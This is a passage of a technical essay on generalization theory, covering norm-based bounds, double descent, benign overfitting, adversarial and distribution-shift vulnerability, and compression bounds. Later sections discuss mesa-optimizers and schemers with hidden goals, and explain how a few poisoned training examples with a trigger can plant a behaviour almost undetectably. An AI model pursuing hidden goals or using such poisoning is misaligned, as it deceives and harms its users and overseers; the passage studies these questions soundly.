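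For a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, a norm-based bound on the error was $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent. A surrogate-based method gave bounds of 35% with a compressed surrogate, 28% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 17% with a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data, each with 99% confidence. Other surrogates gave much looser bounds, up to 82%. The 17% bound, the tightest, relies on testing the surrogate on labelled images it was not trained on. It is therefore close to an ordinary held-out test, and explains no more than such a test would about why the network generalizes.

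## Double descent, and the argument that larger models can be simpler

The textbook U-shaped curve ends roughly where a model fits its training data perfectly, because classical statisticians saw no reason to build anything larger. Zhang and colleagues' networks were well past that point and still did well on real photographs. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) connected the classical curve to results like these by training models of many sizes on the same data. Test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, usually below its first minimum, a pattern they called double descent. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size that can fit the training data perfectly.

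### The second descent

The clearest curves came from random-features models, which compute fixed random waves from the input and learn only how much weight to give each one. Belkin and colleagues fitted such models to 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, just enough to fit every digit, the model had no predictive ability. As they added more features, it improved greatly and eventually predicted better than the best small model. With more than 10,000 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and they always chose the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares.

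All the models past the threshold have zero training error, so a better fit can't explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness, because a richer class contains more functions that pass through all the data, and some of these are smoother. They fitted ten data points with a single input variable, using 40 random features and then 4,000. The scaled norm of the weights fell from about 695 to 159, and the second curve was smoother. Capacity theory recommends restricting the class to exclude bad solutions, but in this example the smaller class excluded the smoother, better ones.

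Their evidence from neural networks was weaker. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits, and test error peaked at about 40,000 weights (roughly 50 hidden units), or one weight for each pairing of an example with an output category. But below this threshold they started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and above it from random weights. Rohin Shah, who summarized this research for the Alignment Newsletter, objected to this in the comments on *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Shah estimated from the plots that test accuracy at the threshold was about 80% with reused weights and 85% without. Without reuse, the peak was so small that Shah thought it might be noise.

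### Wider networks, longer training, more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the curve in networks that people use in practice. They trained ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers), plain five-layer convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models). They varied the width of the layers and trained for a long time, up to 4,000 passes over the data for the ResNets. In many runs they also mislabeled 5% to 20% of the training images.

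Test error peaked where the networks could only just fit the training set. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more wrong labels, more examples or random cropping, moved the peak towards larger networks. Wrong labels also made the peak much higher. With clean labels, the CIFAR-10 curve flattened out near that point instead of peaking, but the curves for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 categories) and translation between languages still peaked. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model family and the true pattern, and that wrong labels are one way to create one.

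VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot locate this peak, because neither depends on how noisy the labels are or how long training lasts. Nakkiran and colleagues defined a replacement, the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$. It is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\{\,n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim D^n}[L_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

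Here $T(S)$ is the model that the procedure returns on sample $S$, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. They hypothesize that raising this number lowers test error when the number is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may raise or lower the error when the two are close. They have no formal definition of "well below" or "close", and no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$, so the hypothesis is hard to refute. But it led them to look for two further effects, and they found both.

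The first is that longer training should act like a larger model, because it lets the procedure fit more examples. In a large ResNet trained with 20% wrong labels, test error fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. In medium-sized networks it followed the ordinary U-shape, for which stopping early is best, and in small ones it only fell. The team saw this second descent over time only in settings with wrong labels.

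However, fitting the wrong labels isn't enough to produce a second descent in test loss. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three plain networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, for at least 100,000 passes through the same 50,000 images. The seven-layer network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes. It then learned the wrong labels while its test loss rose, and after about 7,000 passes the test loss began to fall. The networks with five and three layers fitted the wrong labels just as well and trained for ten times as long, but their test loss had no second descent.

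More data can also hurt, because it raises the interpolation threshold and can leave a given network at the peak in test error. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences raised the test loss of intermediate-sized transformers trained to translate from German to English.

### Why the error peaks

Linear regression has the same peak, which can be calculated exactly. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and the features are independent standard normal variables. Such data are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. The learner fits weights to $p$ of the features using $n$ examples. If many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, it uses the one with the smallest norm, which is the one gradient descent reaches when started from zero.

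Shah gives an example with two features whose true weights are 1 and 1. The first training input is $(-1,3)$, with a true output of 2 that noise raises to 3. The second is $(0,1)$, with a true output of 1 that noise lowers to 0. Only the weights $-3$ and 0 fit both noisy outputs, so errors of 1 in the outputs move the first weight by 4. Now add an irrelevant third feature with values 2 and $-1$. Many sets of weights fit, and the one with the smallest norm is $(-\tfrac29,\tfrac59,\tfrac59)$. The squared distance from the true weights drops from 17 to 2, though setting all the weights to zero would also give 2.

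For the general case, let $s^2$ be the variance of whatever the chosen features cannot explain, which is the noise plus the effect of any relevant features left out. Let $r^2$ be the sum of the squared true weights on the chosen features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved that the expected squared error on a new example is

$$s^2+\frac{s^2p}{n-p-1}\quad\text{for } p\le n-2,$$

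$$s^2+r^2\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+\frac{s^2n}{p-n-1}\quad\text{for } p\ge n+2,$$

and infinite in between. The first $s^2$ is unavoidable. The terms with a fraction of $s^2$ are the variance, and the term with $r^2$ is the bias. The bias arises because $n$ examples determine the weights in only $n$ of the $p$ directions, and the smallest solution is zero in all the others. (Some of this term is variance on a stricter definition, because which directions are lost depends on the sample.)

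The variance past the threshold comes from dividing by small numbers. To fit the noise in one example's output without changing the fit to the others, the learner can use only the part of that example's input that is not a linear combination of the other $n-1$ inputs. The shorter this part is, the larger the weights must be. Its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $p-n+1$ degrees of freedom, so the reciprocal of the squared length averages $1/(p-n-1)$. Multiplying by the noise variance $s^2$ and summing over the $n$ examples gives the variance formula, $ns^2/(p-n-1)$.

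The table shows the result for 100 examples with $s^2=1$ and $r^2=10$, if all the relevant features are among the first 50. It leaves out the unavoidable error.

| Features $p$ | Variance | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

Adding features drives the variance towards zero, but the model also recovers less of the signal. Past the threshold, the total error is lowest at about 148 features, where it is 5.4. It then climbs towards 10, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The second descent ends far above the error of the 50-feature model.

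The second descent goes below the first minimum only if the data has some structure. In Belkin, Hsu and Xu's main example, the signal is spread over 100 weak features and the learner picks among them at random. With their settings of 40 examples, a noise variance of 0.04 and squared true weights that sum to 1, their formula gives a total error of 1.04 with no features, 1.7 with 20, 1.6 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model has the lowest error. If the squared weights instead fall off as $1/j^2$ and the learner adds the features in order of importance, the error is 0.12 with about 14 features and never falls below 0.44 past the threshold. The largest model is thus the best choice when useful information is spread thinly and nobody knows where it is, as is roughly true of the pixels in a photograph. Fitting noise harmlessly requires a different structure, in which the inputs vary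 much more in a few directions than in the rest.

The formula also explains how extra data can increase error. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) fixes the number of features at 1,000 and varies the number of examples, with $r^2=1$ and a noise variance of 0.01. Excluding the unavoidable error, the error rises from 0.19 with 900 examples to 1.1 with 990.

### Whether parameters are the right thing to count

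Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from plotting two different things on one axis. They reanalysed the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues used methods other than neural networks. In the decision-tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree by allowing it more leaves. Once the tree fit all the data, it couldn't usefully grow further, so they averaged more and more trees instead. Error has the classical U shape when plotted against the number of leaves, but only falls when plotted against the number of trees. The second descent starts where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

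In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm fit with more features than examples is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step finds the $n$ main directions of variation in the inputs without using the labels, and the second fits $n$ ordinary weights to those directions. Past the threshold, extra features improve the directions but don't add fitted weights. Curth and colleagues could produce any number of peaks by alternating between adding weights and adding spare features.

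They then propose a better measure of complexity. All these methods predict with weighted sums of the training labels, and they use the weights to calculate how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs. This number stops increasing past the threshold, so when they plotted error against it, the curves became U-shaped again.

The objection is decisive for the trees, where the experimenters changed the method halfway. For regression it is more of a reinterpretation, because someone who keeps adding features and running gradient descent from zero weights gets the peak without changing the method at the threshold. The restored U-curve doesn't rescue capacity theory, because the effective number of parameters depends on the trained model and the inputs it receives, while capacity is a property of the whole model class.

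Curth and colleagues limited their claim to methods other than deep learning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied their measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn functions that are more complex on unseen examples. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion with another measure, effective dimensionality. Among networks with almost no training loss, effective dimensionality closely tracked test performance, even though it is calculated using only the training data.

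### How much a language model can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the threshold for language models in bits. They count a piece of data as memorized to the extent that the model lets it be stored in fewer bits. They trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so any saving must come from memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The models memorized small data sets completely. On larger ones, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

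The finite-class calculation for a million-weight network used 32 bits per weight. Using 3.6 bits instead would lower the bound from 15 to 5, which is still vacuous.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on varying amounts of real text. Test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model without enough room to store examples separately has to store what they have in common. In the image experiments, the best networks were usually large enough to memorize everything, but here the improvement came on the other side of the peak, where the model was too small to do so.

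Large language models are normally trained on far more data than they have the capacity to store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, so the text is about 2,000 times too big, before allowing for how well it compresses. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models of up to about 20 million parameters, so the figure for 8 billion is an extrapolation. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller and can easily fit within a model's capacity.

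### The hope that a small model has no room

These results matter to an older debate about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well by some internal goal. Training selects a model for its behaviour, so its internal goal may differ from the one its developers intended.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether minimal circuits are free of optimizers with their own goals. A minimal circuit is the smallest network of elementary operations that solves a given task. One reason to hope so is that such an optimizer has to work out that doing the task well serves its goal before it does the task. A circuit that skipped this first step would be smaller, so the smallest circuit shouldn't contain it. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that a schemer's extra reasoning may reduce its performance. In practice, the hope is that developers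 could keep a model so small that it only has room for the task.

Double descent is a problem for the practical version. In Belkin and colleagues' random-features experiment, the smallest model that fitted all the training data had the highest test error. This doesn't settle Christiano's question, because a minimal circuit is the smallest of all possible circuits, not just the smallest in one model family. But if some training labels are wrong, even a minimal circuit that fits them all must store the mistakes.

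A size limit strict enough to rule out search would probably also rule out most of what people want the model for. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 450 kilobytes, and a programmer can write a basic search procedure in a few kilobytes. This comparison is only suggestive, because storing a program isn't the same as running it.

### Hubinger's argument from double descent

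Hubinger came at the question from the other end. Some people expected the inductive biases of training to matter less and less as models and data sets grew. In a second post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), he used double descent to argue that they don't:

1. Among models with zero training error, larger ones do better on new data.
2. They all fit the training data equally well, so the improvement must come from the inductive bias of training, which has more solutions to choose from in a larger model.
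3. This bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, so the larger models are simpler.
4. Optimizers are simple, compact procedures, so the pressure towards them does not fade as models grow.

The first step describes a situation that developers usually avoid. A commenter called samsamoa replied that double descent appears only when training goes on far longer than necessary, and that it disappears if training ends once error on held-out data stops improving. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly agree, but they found one exception, in which ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels still showed a peak even with the best stopping time. Explicit regularization can also remove the peak, and in linear regression the right amount removes it completely. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists double descent's practical irrelevance among its criticisms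 for similar reasons.

Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak, but answered that double descent still helps explain why bigger models are better. In his view, they can fit larger data sets and also have better inductive biases. Samsamoa thought both factors improve performance smoothly at all sizes, with no sharp change from one to the other. That may well be true, and it would remove the strongest part of Hubinger's argument. If all the models have zero training error, only inductive bias can explain why some do better. With early stopping, the larger models may also fit the real pattern better, so double descent no longer shows how much of the improvement is due to inductive bias.

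Shah also objected that powerful AI systems would have far more data than they could fit. He noted that the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, still underfitted its data. Morris and colleagues' measurements support him for pretraining. But they also suggest another argument for Hubinger's conclusion, since a model that can't store its examples separately is under pressure to find compact general procedures. That pressure comes from limited capacity, so it would weaken if models grew and the data did not.

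Shah also doubted the second step, arguing that whatever biases training toward good solutions should operate throughout training, including at the threshold. Hubinger answered that training mainly reduces error, and its other biases only affect which solution it reaches among those with equal error. At the threshold there are few such solutions, so these biases have little effect. This is what happens in linear regression, where one set of weights fits at the threshold and infinitely many fit beyond it. Nobody had shown this for deep networks, and Shah found it implausible as an explanation of the second descent over training time, because a network would first have to memorize the noise in a bad way and then in a better one.

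The third step depends on what "simple" means. The commenter John_Maxwell pointed out that it can mean smooth or short to describe, and that a function can be one without being the other. A tall square wave, for example, takes few words to describe but isn't smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description. Rounding the weights shortens the description but doesn't make the model smoother. Belkin and colleagues' evidence is about smoothness, but the argument about optimizers depends on short descriptions.

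Even smoothness depends on how the model is set up. In *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points from a cubic curve, and the result followed the true curve closely. A reader noticed that they had scaled the basis polynomials so that small weights favour low degrees. With equal scaling, the high-degree fit was much worse. The team tried equal scaling and agreed that the choice matters, though they still found the degree-1,000 fit less bad than the degree-20 fit.

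Hubinger himself doubted that larger models literally have shorter descriptions, because their weights contain a lot of noise, but he suspected that their "essential complexity" was lower. Later evidence tends to support this guess. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that larger models can be more compressible in the second descent, and in 2026 researchers found that larger models compress to fewer bits at equal loss.

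The last step is the weakest. As John_Maxwell argued, optimizers and the functions that training finds may both be compressible, but it doesn't follow that training finds optimizers.

A computer program for search is short because it can repeat the same few lines thousands of times. An ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so it needs separate weights for each round of the search and has to learn each set separately. A long search is therefore not simple for such a network. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so its number of layers still limits how many successive steps it can take within one pass. Recurrent networks do not have this limit because they feed their results back into the same weights. A language model that writes out its reasoning also avoids the limit, because each step it writes becomes input for the next, and it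 can continue a search for as long as it keeps writing.

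## Benign overfitting in linear regression, and what it leaves exposed

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which a linear model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. When inputs vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, the model can absorb noise without losing much of the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues called this benign overfitting, but Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies bad results on new data.

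### Two effective ranks

The setting is linear regression again, with true weights $\theta^*$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and fewer examples than coordinates. Like gradient descent from zero, the learner takes the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly:

$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs, and $y$ lists their outputs.

Whether this solution predicts well depends mostly on how the inputs' variance is spread. Choose coordinates that are uncorrelated and order them by variance, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ Let $V_k$ be the total variance of the directions that remain after the first $k$, and $Q_k$ the sum of the squares of their variances. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for these remaining directions:

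$$r_k=V_k/\lambda_{k+1},\qquad R_k=V_k^2/Q_k.$$

Both ranks count the remaining directions, but the count is lower when the variance is spread unevenly among them. Both equal $p$ if $p$ directions remain and all have the same variance, and both are close to 1 if one direction has almost all the remaining variance.

The index $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant above 1. The proof uses it to divide the directions into $k^*$ strong ones, where the learner estimates weights in the ordinary way, and the remaining weak ones, which absorb the noise. The learner itself does not use this division.

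The excess error is the expected squared error on new data beyond that of the best linear rule. If $r_0\le n$, then with high probability it is at most a constant times

$$\|\theta^*\|^2\lambda_1\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}}+\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big),$$

leaving aside how the bound depends on the tolerated probability of failure. The term with $\theta^*$ is the signal part, the error from recovering the true weights from a finite sample. The term with $\sigma^2$ is the noise part, and up to a constant it is also a lower bound. If $k^*$ exceeds a certain fraction of $n$, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of the noise variance.

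### Ten strong directions and a million weak ones

Suppose the inputs have ten directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.0001, and there are 10,000 examples. The variances sum to 110 and the largest is 1, so $r_0=110$. Removing fewer than ten directions leaves $r_k$ just above 100, far below $n$. Removing all ten leaves a million equal directions, so $r_{10}$ and $R_{10}$ are both 1,000,000. Then $k^*=10$, as long as $b$ is between 1 and 100, and the noise part is

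$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{10}{10{,}000}+\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\Big)=\sigma^2(0.001+0.01).$$

The 0.001 is the usual error from estimating ten weights from 10,000 noisy examples. The 0.01 comes from fitting the noise. The part of a training input that lies in the weak directions has a squared length of about 100. The weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about 0.1. To fit an error of $\varepsilon$ in one example's output, the learner can add $\varepsilon/100$ times that example's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by $\varepsilon$, and for any other input by only about $0.001\varepsilon$. For a new input, 10,000 of these small changes with random signs add up to about $0.1\sigma$, whose square is $0.01\sigma^2$.

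The learner also fits a little of the signal with the weak directions, which shrinks the strong weights by about 1%. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, has the same effect. The weak directions therefore regularize the model without an explicit penalty.

Changing the spectrum can ruin either half of this arrangement:

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Noise part, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ | Shrinkage of strong weights |
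|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

With only 20,000 weak directions, the total weak variance is still 100, but the examples' weak parts overlap so much that fitting the noise adds about as much error as the noise itself. The ratio $n/R$ is 0.5 here, while the exact formula for equal directions gives about 1. With a million directions of variance 0.01, fitting the noise adds little error, but the learner also fits half the signal with weak directions, and that half is useless on new inputs. There must be enough weak directions to fit the noise with little added error, but their total variance must be small enough that they don't also fit much of the signal.

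A spectrum that falls off quickly is harmful whatever the sample size. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, $r_k$ is 2 for every $k$, so no $k^*$ exists. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, benign overfitting is rare. Bartlett and colleagues found that when the variances are proportional to $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, it occurs only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, which is barely fast enough decay for the variances to have a finite sum. A much wider range of spectra allows benign overfitting if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

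### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Real tasks don't usually gain input dimensions as people collect more data. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore kept the task fixed and asked where a method's error ends up as the number of examples grows. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest possible value, even though the training data are noisy.
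- **Tempered:** the error settles above the lowest possible value, but the model remains useful.
- **Catastrophic:** the error grows without limit in regression, or reaches chance in classification.

Copying the output of the nearest training example is tempered overfitting. The copy includes that example's noise, so the excess squared error approaches the noise variance.

Kernel regression, which is linear regression on features defined by a measure of similarity between inputs, can show all three. If the variance of the $i$-th feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the total error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, so the excess is $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. The Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data has $\alpha=1+1/d$, so ten-dimensional data would give an excess of 10% of the noise variance. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic because its variances fall faster than any power. Adding a fixed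 ridge penalty makes either kernel benign. The derivation uses non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, but its results closely matched the experiments.

Neural networks trained until they fit every label showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually lowered test accuracy by roughly one point. Stopping training early brought networks close to benign overfitting. In a simple regression task, test error was nearly optimal early on, then rose once training error fell below the noise level.

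So when ordinary networks fit wrong labels, the overfitting is not really benign, at least at the moderate scale of these experiments. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the benign results for neural networks require the input dimension to be much larger than the number of examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition, since it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

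### Other norms, classifiers and transformers

Recent work has extended the theory in several directions, but *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still says that benign overfitting is far less well understood beyond linear regression. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) notes that earlier results for linear classifiers covered only rather specialized settings.

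The choice of norm matters because some optimizers favour solutions that are small in a different norm. Adam, for example, can select the solution whose largest single weight is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that benign overfitting can occur for this norm and for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$, without assuming Gaussian inputs. For the largest-weight norm, with $N$ weak directions of variance $s^2$, their conditions include $s^2N^2\ll n\ll N$. The spectrum with a million weak directions fails the left-hand inequality by a factor of 10,000, so data that are benign for gradient descent may not be benign for Adam.

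Earlier work had shown the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute weights, to be benign for Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir found that with inputs of fixed size and random sign, the excess error can grow like $\sigma^2\log n$.

In classification, too, the same data can suit one optimizer and not another. In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) compared gradient descent with an idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer that gives equal weight to every direction in a matrix update. Each input was a matrix containing a shared signal and a "shortcut" unique to that example, which a classifier could use to memorize a wrong label. They used 100 examples and flipped each label with probability 45%. Both methods fitted every training label after one step. When the shortcuts shared one direction, the Muon-like method was nearly perfect on new data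 and gradient descent was close to chance. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent did substantially better.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tested transformers on in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. The transformers memorized wrong labels among those examples and still classified new cases accurately, but only when the two classes were far enough apart.

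### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Even where overfitting is benign, the theorem only limits average error on the training distribution, and the noise is still in the weights. In the worked example, the weights that fit the noise have a squared length of $10{,}000\,\sigma^2/100=100\sigma^2$, so their length is $10\sigma$. An ordinary input has a length of about 10.5. Moving it a distance of 1 in a random direction changes the prediction by about $0.01\sigma$. Moving it the same distance in the direction of the noise-fitting weights changes the prediction by $10\sigma$, about a thousand times as much.

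*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proved that this is a general problem. As the number of examples grows, the ordinary excess error of the minimum-norm solution tends to zero, while its worst-case error under perturbations of any fixed size grows without limit. This can happen even when the true function is perfectly robust, and the result requires only that the noise is not too small. Without noise, the vulnerability disappears. Hao and Zhang found the same pattern in very wide two-layer networks, using a linear approximation to training.

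If the variances and the true weights fall off slowly enough, no ridge penalty gives both robustness and ordinary error that shrinks as fast as the interpolator's. In the worked example, the variances drop abruptly after ten directions, so discarding the rest would solve the problem. Hao and Zhang point out that a learner usually does not know which directions to discard.

The vulnerability extends beyond linear models. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly. Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing only one class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled training point. If so, every input is within $2\rho$ of a point that the classifier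 gets wrong, however it behaves elsewhere. An adversary who can move inputs that far can always cause an error, even if ordinary test error is zero.

For real photographs, if clusters must be small enough that a change of $2\rho$ is inconspicuous, there might be too many for any data set to include a mislabeled example in each. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthened the theorem considerably, but found that natural label errors hurt robustness less than uniformly random ones.

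Sanyal and colleagues found experimental support for the basic mechanism. They made a data set by adding random noise to two images of handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, and flipped some labels. For a range of flip rates, ordinary test error stayed close to zero while the error on adversarial inputs rose sharply. The successful adversarial inputs clustered around the mislabelled training examples.

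Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, makes it harder for the network to memorize mislabelled examples. When 15% of the MNIST digits had random labels, an ordinary network fitted every training example. An adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 had random labels, though it still memorized most of the random labels. Adversarially trained networks also missed rare but correctly labelled examples, such as an unusual-looking cat, because a network cannot easily distinguish them from mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, increasingly strong adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed test images from 95.25% to 92.77% and then 81.62%. Gaining robustness to small perturbations therefore meant losing some accuracy on unusual inputs, which are also a safety concern.

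Other results are more favourable. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal ordinary and adversarial error, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang argue that this result is compatible with their own theorem because it assumes a low noise level. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved a similar result for a simplified image transformer when the signal is strong enough. Their data model has random background patches but no wrong labels, so the result doesn't show that a transformer can memorize them safely.

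### Inputs from a different distribution

Nobody has to attack a model for its weak directions to matter. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while their relation to the outputs stays the same. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, showed that the noise part then becomes, up to a constant,

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i\le k}q_i+\frac{n}{V_k^2}\sum_{i>k}q_i\lambda_i^2\Big),$$

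where $q_i$ is the variance of direction $i$ in the new data divided by its variance in the training data, $V_k$ is still the total weak variance in the training data, and $k$ plays the role of $k^*$. In the worked example, raising the weak variances from 0.0001 to 0.01 after training raises the second term from 0.01 to 1. Each weak direction still has only a hundredth of a strong one's variance, but the noise that the model memorized now does as much damage as fresh noise of the same size.

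Some distribution shifts improve performance. Blurring an image reduces variation in its weak directions, and Mallinar and colleagues found that linear interpolators could do better on blurred photographs than on the originals. Adding pixel noise had the opposite effect. They saw the same pattern in neural networks when the input dimension exceeded the number of training examples.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting stays benign as long as the shift in the strong directions is limited and the total variance in the weak directions does not grow much. How the new data distribute that total among the weak directions doesn't matter. In the worked example, all 100 units of weak variance could move into a single direction without changing the 0.01. If the total grows substantially, ridge regression's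 excess error may shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. Regression on the main directions alone keeps the faster rate of $1/n$ if those directions contain most of the signal.

### Poisoned training data

Sanyal and colleagues warned that an attacker could plant wrong labels to make a model vulnerable without lowering its test accuracy. In 2025, researchers found a related weakness in language models of different sizes, where a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a behaviour, even though the larger models had trained on much more clean text. If the attack had depended on poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker would have needed more poisoned documents for the larger models.

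Linear regression can reproduce this. Suppose an attacker adds a fixed trigger pattern to $m$ training inputs in the worked example and raises their outputs by an amount $E$. The trigger lies in the weak directions and has the same length as an ordinary input's component in those directions. On a new input with the trigger, the prediction rises by about $mE/(m+1)$, which is half of $E$ for one poisoned example and 90% for nine. Without the trigger, the prediction changes by only about $0.001E$, so the attack is almost undetectable from average error. The formula does not depend on the number of clean examples as long as that number is far below a million.

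The analogy fails when clean examples far outnumber the directions. The regression then can't fit each example separately, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the clean data. Large language models normally train on far more text than they can memorize, so on this analogy clean text should dilute the poison. A closer linear analogy may be a trigger in a direction where clean inputs don't vary. Clean examples then contain no evidence against the planted behaviour, so adding more has no effect on it, whether or not the model fits its training data perfectly.

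## Bounds from compressing the trained network

The finite-class bound applies the same penalty to every model in the class, whether describing the model takes a few lines of code or a million arbitrary numbers. A learner can instead assign different penalties before seeing the data, and it then gets a tighter guarantee if training returns a model with a small penalty. Compression bounds base each model's penalty on the number of bits needed to describe it.

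### Paying by the bit

We fix a code in advance, in practice a file format and a program that turns each file back into a network. Let $L(h)$ be the length in bits of the file for model $h$. No file may be the beginning of another, so that the program can detect where each one ends. Kraft's inequality for such codes then implies that the numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ sum to at most 1 over all models $h$.

For one model fixed in advance, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The finite-class bound gives every model an equal share of the tolerated failure probability $\delta$. Here model $h$ gets the share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ instead. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

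$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ this holds for every model at once, including whichever one training returns.

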